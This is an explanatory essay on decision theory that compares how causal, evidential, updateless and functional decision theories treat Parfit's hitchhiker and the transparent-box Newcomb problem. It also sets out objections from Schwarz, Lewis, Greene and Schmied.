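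Some of Yudkowsky's remarks suggest that the agent should use the probabilities from before the rescue. In 2009 he required only that the driver predict with reasonable accuracy, and in 2016 he wrote that even a fairly good reader of faces could matter to someone who values the improved chance of survival at more than $1,000. The mugging suggests the opposite. A TDT agent refuses Omega because it considers the result of a coin toss that it cannot affect, so it would be odd for it to ignore evidence about a driver's error that it also cannot affect. If it does consider that evidence, its choice at the cash machine depends on q, and TDT has no stated rule for setting q.

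## From 2009 to now: choosing a policy before the rescue is known

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, does not require q, the traveller's own estimate of the chance that he would pay. An updateless traveller judges each possible response to seeing the town by the probabilities he held before anyone stopped for him, without treating his rescue as evidence about the driver or himself. This leads him to pay.

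### A traveller who does not update

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) describes the agent making the choice as a program with source code S. The program receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. It also has a list of the worlds it cares about, with a probability for each, and any of these worlds may run S. For each possible output, the program works out how all the worlds would go if S returned that output on input X, and it picks the output with the highest expected value. A world can depend on the output without running S, for instance if it contains a different program that always gives the same answer as S.

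Dai works through counterfactual mugging this way, and the same method handles the hitchhiker just as easily. Let X be "I am in town". The driver reads the traveller correctly in one world, with probability 0.99, and misreads him in the other. In both, she bases her decision on what S returns for X.

| Response to "I am in town" | She reads him correctly (0.99) | She misreads him (0.01) | Expected value |
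|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $999,000 | 0 | $989,010 |
| Refuse | 0 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

As with the phone transfer, paying is the better policy if the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03%, which is barely better than a coin toss. The updateless traveller gets the same two totals as the blindfolded EDT agent, but does so while looking at the cash machine.

His arrival in town doesn't change the ranking because he keeps every cell in the table. A traveller who updates crosses out the cells where he dies and compares only the two that are left. Dai's program may ignore a world only if that world never runs S on X and doesn't depend on what S would return for X. It can't ignore either column here, because in both the driver considers how the traveller would respond to seeing the town. The traveller uses the sight of the town only to identify which situation he is choosing a response to.

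An agent that chooses this way can still use evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and the program must give the probability that each ball drawn will be red. After one red ball, the best answer is 4/9, the same as for an agent who updates. The worlds where the first ball was white don't affect this answer, because nothing in them depends on how the program responds to a red one. But the world where the traveller dies does affect which policy is best, because the driver left him in the desert based on what he would do on reaching town.

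The table depends on the assumption that the driver's prediction varies with the traveller's output. Dai leaves this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and calls the handling of logical uncertainty an open problem.

### Functional decision theory and the two full boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same verdict with functional decision theory (FDT), in which the agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results. They write CDT and FDT in matching notation:

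- CDT: maximise E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- FDT: maximise E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the value of the outcome, "do" stands for surgery, x is what the agent has observed, and P and G are the agent's probabilities and graph. In the CDT formula, the agent takes x as given. The FDT formula does not condition on x, which appears only in the name of the node on which the agent performs surgery, "what my function returns on seeing x". A traveller who sees the town therefore switches to a different node and leaves his probabilities as they were. This removes the ambiguity of "rest of universe" in the 2009 formula for TDT.

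Yudkowsky and Soares do the detailed calculation for Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and argue that taking one box there is "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box only if she predicts that the agent, after seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in the other box. Likewise, the driver provides a rescue worth $1,000,000 only if she predicts that the traveller, after seeing the town, would pay $1,000.

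In a numerical example that supports this, the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty.

- An agent who leaves the $1,000 on seeing two full boxes gets $1,000,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and $1,000 in the other, for an average of $990,010.
- An agent who takes both gets $1,001,000 in one case out of 100 and $1,000 in the rest, for an average of $11,000.

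The gap is $979,010, exactly the gap between paying and refusing in the desert. In fact, if you subtract $1,000 from every outcome, you get the traveller's table. (One line of their working lists "full" as an observation beside the surgery, but the sums that follow count the cases where the box is empty, so they do not condition on it.)

Their graph also helps with the worry that a refuser left in the desert never makes the decision that led the driver to leave him there. The agent has one response to a full box and another to an empty one, and the prediction determines which of them controls her body. When she imagines that she would take both boxes on seeing them full, she also imagines that she is probably looking at an empty box, so that this response doesn't control her body. Similarly, a refuser's response to reaching town affects the driver's prediction even if he never gets there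 to act on it.

Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to framing, since one story focuses on money left in a box and the other on death in a desert. Refusing to pay also means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust, and they rely mainly on results: "Parfit's desert is stacked high with the corpses of such agents." But a defender of CDT can use the same explanation to argue that, if gratitude makes paying look right, the hitchhiker is poor evidence that a purely selfish agent should pay.

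### Which change makes the traveller pay

FDT and CDT agents differ in what they take themselves to control and in whether they condition on what they see. Arguments about TDT often conflated these two differences. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate them by giving each variable in a graph a second node, which holds the rule that governs it. For a decision, the rule is the agent's policy. The driver's prediction depends on the traveller's policy, so intervening on the policy changes the prediction, while intervening on the act of paying does not.

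MacDermott and colleagues then sort theories in two ways. An agent can work out the results of its choice from evidence, from ordinary physical causes, or from logical ones, where setting its output also sets the output of anything else that computes the same function. It can also be "updateful", meaning that it conditions on its observations, or updateless. They work out what each of the six resulting theories recommends in both versions of Newcomb's problem and in a prisoner's dilemma between twins, where two agents with the same source code must each cooperate or defect. They do not discuss the hitchhiker, but what each theory recommends there follows from what it recommends for the transparent boxes.

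| Theory | Closed box | Transparent boxes | Hitchhiker | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one | both | refuse | cooperate |
| CDT | both | both | refuse | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one | both | refuse | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one | one | pay | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one | one | pay | defect |
| FDT | one | one | pay | cooperate |

Agents pay if and only if they don't condition on being in town, whether or not their graphs include the logical node. An updateless CDT agent pays even with only physical causes in his graph, because he already had his policy in the desert and it showed on his face. Logical causes do matter for the twins, because neither twin's policy physically causes the other's.

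Choosing a whole policy instead of an act is not enough either. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent who compares policies while still conditioning on what he has seen will generally do what he would have done by comparing acts, so the traveller still refuses to pay.

This explains much of the trouble over TDT. Yudkowsky's calculator example supports using the logical node, but the logical node alone gives updateful FDT, which refuses to pay. MacDermott and colleagues knew of no earlier version of updateful FDT in the literature, but TDT with the rescue held fixed behaves just like it. TDT with the rescue recomputed doesn't fit any row, because the agent stops conditioning on the effects of its output but still conditions on everything else it has observed.

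The hitchhiker also doesn't need FDT's account of logical causes, which is the theory's least developed part. You could in principle measure what each policy is worth to an updateless CDT agent by randomly assigning policies to travellers before they meet the driver, then counting the survivors and their money. Nobody knows how to run the equivalent experiment for a logical cause. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out logical dependencies from observation is perhaps the largest open problem in their theory.

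### What does a perfect driver predict about a refuser?

If the driver predicts perfectly, even the policy of refusing to pay is hard to define. She has to predict what a traveller who never pays would do in town, but since she is never wrong, he can never be in town. *A Short Note on UDT* points out that anything follows from a contradiction, so by assuming he is in town, one could prove both that he pays and that he refuses. Her prediction then seems to have no content.

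In the solution offered there, the driver predicts how the hitchhiker would respond to an input. A program given the sights and memories of someone in town will do something with them, even if it only crashes, whether or not the situation they describe is possible. A committed refuser returns "refuse", so the driver can leave him behind, and his policy has a definite value of 0. MacDermott and colleagues similarly let the prediction in the transparent-box problem depend on the agent's policy, because if it depended on the act itself, an agent who took one box only on seeing no million could make every prediction false.

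A commenter on the post objected that this throws away useful understanding, because observations tell an agent about the world as well as selecting a response from a list. The commenter thought an agent should treat an impossible situation as one it could find itself in. The reply was that a committed refuser could work out that the situation is impossible. He would then need a logic that tolerates contradictions, and since there are probably several, someone would have to justify choosing one.

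The difficulty disappears if the driver makes even rare mistakes. In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018), she draws a number from 1 to 10,000, picks up anyone if it is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. Someone who refuses to pay can then reach town without contradiction, because she may have drawn a 1. A policy of paying is worth $999,000, and a policy of refusing is worth $100 on average. As her mistakes become rarer, the value of refusing approaches 0, which is the value the input rule gives for a perfect driver, so UDT's verdict doesn't depend on the contradictory case.

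### "How is that even relevant?"

By the time the traveller chooses whether to pay, the driver has already rescued him, whether or not her predictions are perfect. Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it, calls advice that disregards such facts "insane" in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his leading example, you are being blackmailed and can avoid ruin by paying $1, but under FDT you should refuse because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. "How is that even relevant?" he asks, since you are already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be. The traveller could raise the same objection at the cash machine, where he can no longer be left in the desert.

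Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. He also disputes that FDT agents do better. Yudkowsky and Soares compare everyone who would pay with everyone who would refuse, including those left in the desert, so the payers do far better. Schwarz would compare only the people who face the choice, and among them the rare refuser is richer than any payer. When a commenter objected that such refusers are rare or impossible, Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he thinks it is fairer to judge a theory by how it performs in each decision problem, however the agent came to face it.

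Schwarz also objects to what the agent is supposed to imagine. FDT sometimes values an act by looking only at worlds where nobody performs it. With a perfect driver, for example, refusing to pay gets its value of 0 from a world where the traveller dies before he can refuse. Schwarz would prefer the theory to consider what would happen if FDT returned "refuse", rather than what would happen if the agent refused. He also wonders why the agent must suppose something mathematically impossible when it could suppose "I am the kind of agent who refuses", which is an ordinary possibility. That change would bring FDT close to the updateless theories that need no logical causes. It wouldn't answer his main objection, because he doesn't think that how the traveller got to town bears on what the traveller should do there.

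Causal theorists have long had a reply to the point about results. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answers the taunt that one-boxers end up with millions by saying that "the riches were reserved for the irrational." According to Yudkowsky and Soares, James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, similarly holds that the predictor rewards irrationality and that an agent is no less rational for landing in a situation that punishes rational predispositions. On this view, the better type of agent to be may perform the worse act, much as Parfit thought. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to keep the word "rational" for a procedure that recommends its own use. They add that even a causal theorist would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, though he could agree and still say that her payment was a mistake.

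Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, recasts the disagreement as a choice between two experiments. In Parfit's hitchhiker, you could take travellers who have reached town and make some pay and others refuse. The refusers would end up $1,000 richer. Or you could give travellers different decision theories before they enter the desert, and those whose theory recommends paying would do far better. Both experiments measure ordinary causal effects and differ only in what the experimenter varies. Greene argues for varying the theory, to tie rationality more closely to success.

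In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, one speaker objects that such comparisons are unfair because the richer agents had different opportunities. That is true of the payers, who nearly all get a ride. But they get it because of what they would do in town, which is all the driver cares about. The comparison's fairness to a man at the cash machine depends on whether he can still choose his policy, and the two sides disagree about that.

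### Keeping to the policy out of loyalty

Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* lets the causal theorist call refusing rational, but has the traveller pay anyway. The traveller once made a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have bound himself to do. In town he sees that he would have bound himself to pay, so he pays out of loyalty to his past self, although he thinks it irrational. He doesn't have to believe that his choice affects the past. Schmied thinks the framing ultimately fails, but offers it as something that philosophers who find FDT absurd could accept, since it leads to the same acts as FDT.

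Kavka would doubt that anyone can acquire such a commitment just because it is useful. Schmied replies, in effect, that people do this all the time, for example when they tell themselves at night to get up early and then do it. The great commitment is more general than an intention to drink one toxin. It resembles the trustworthy character that Parfit thought a traveller might sensibly have acquired years before.

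Timing is a bigger problem. Suppose the traveller first hears of the great commitment when he is already in town. Making it may help him with future drivers, but he gains nothing by applying it to the debt he already owes. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would likewise give up CDT for future problems but keep it for those already under way. Schmied thinks the gap hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has predicted them closely enough before they made the commitment, but the driver in the desert has predicted the traveller that closely. An updateless traveller has no such gap, because his reason for paying doesn't depend on an earlier commitment.

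Keeping to the policy costs the traveller only $1,000. Schmied also discusses a case, adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill, in which the loss is much greater. You must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box will cover your living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. A predictor, now long dead, predicted which box you would take if you saw a bomb in the left-hand one. If it predicted that you would take the right-hand box, the left-hand box contains a bomb. Otherwise, the left-hand box is empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. You look in the left-hand box and see a bomb.

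Judged in advance, a policy of taking the left-hand box even then spares you the cleaning, with a one in a trillion trillion risk of burning to death. Under FDT, you should therefore take the bomb unless you think death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning. The argument for paying the driver uses the same form of calculation, so a traveller who pays for that reason has to accept this result too, or explain why the calculation applies only to the fare.
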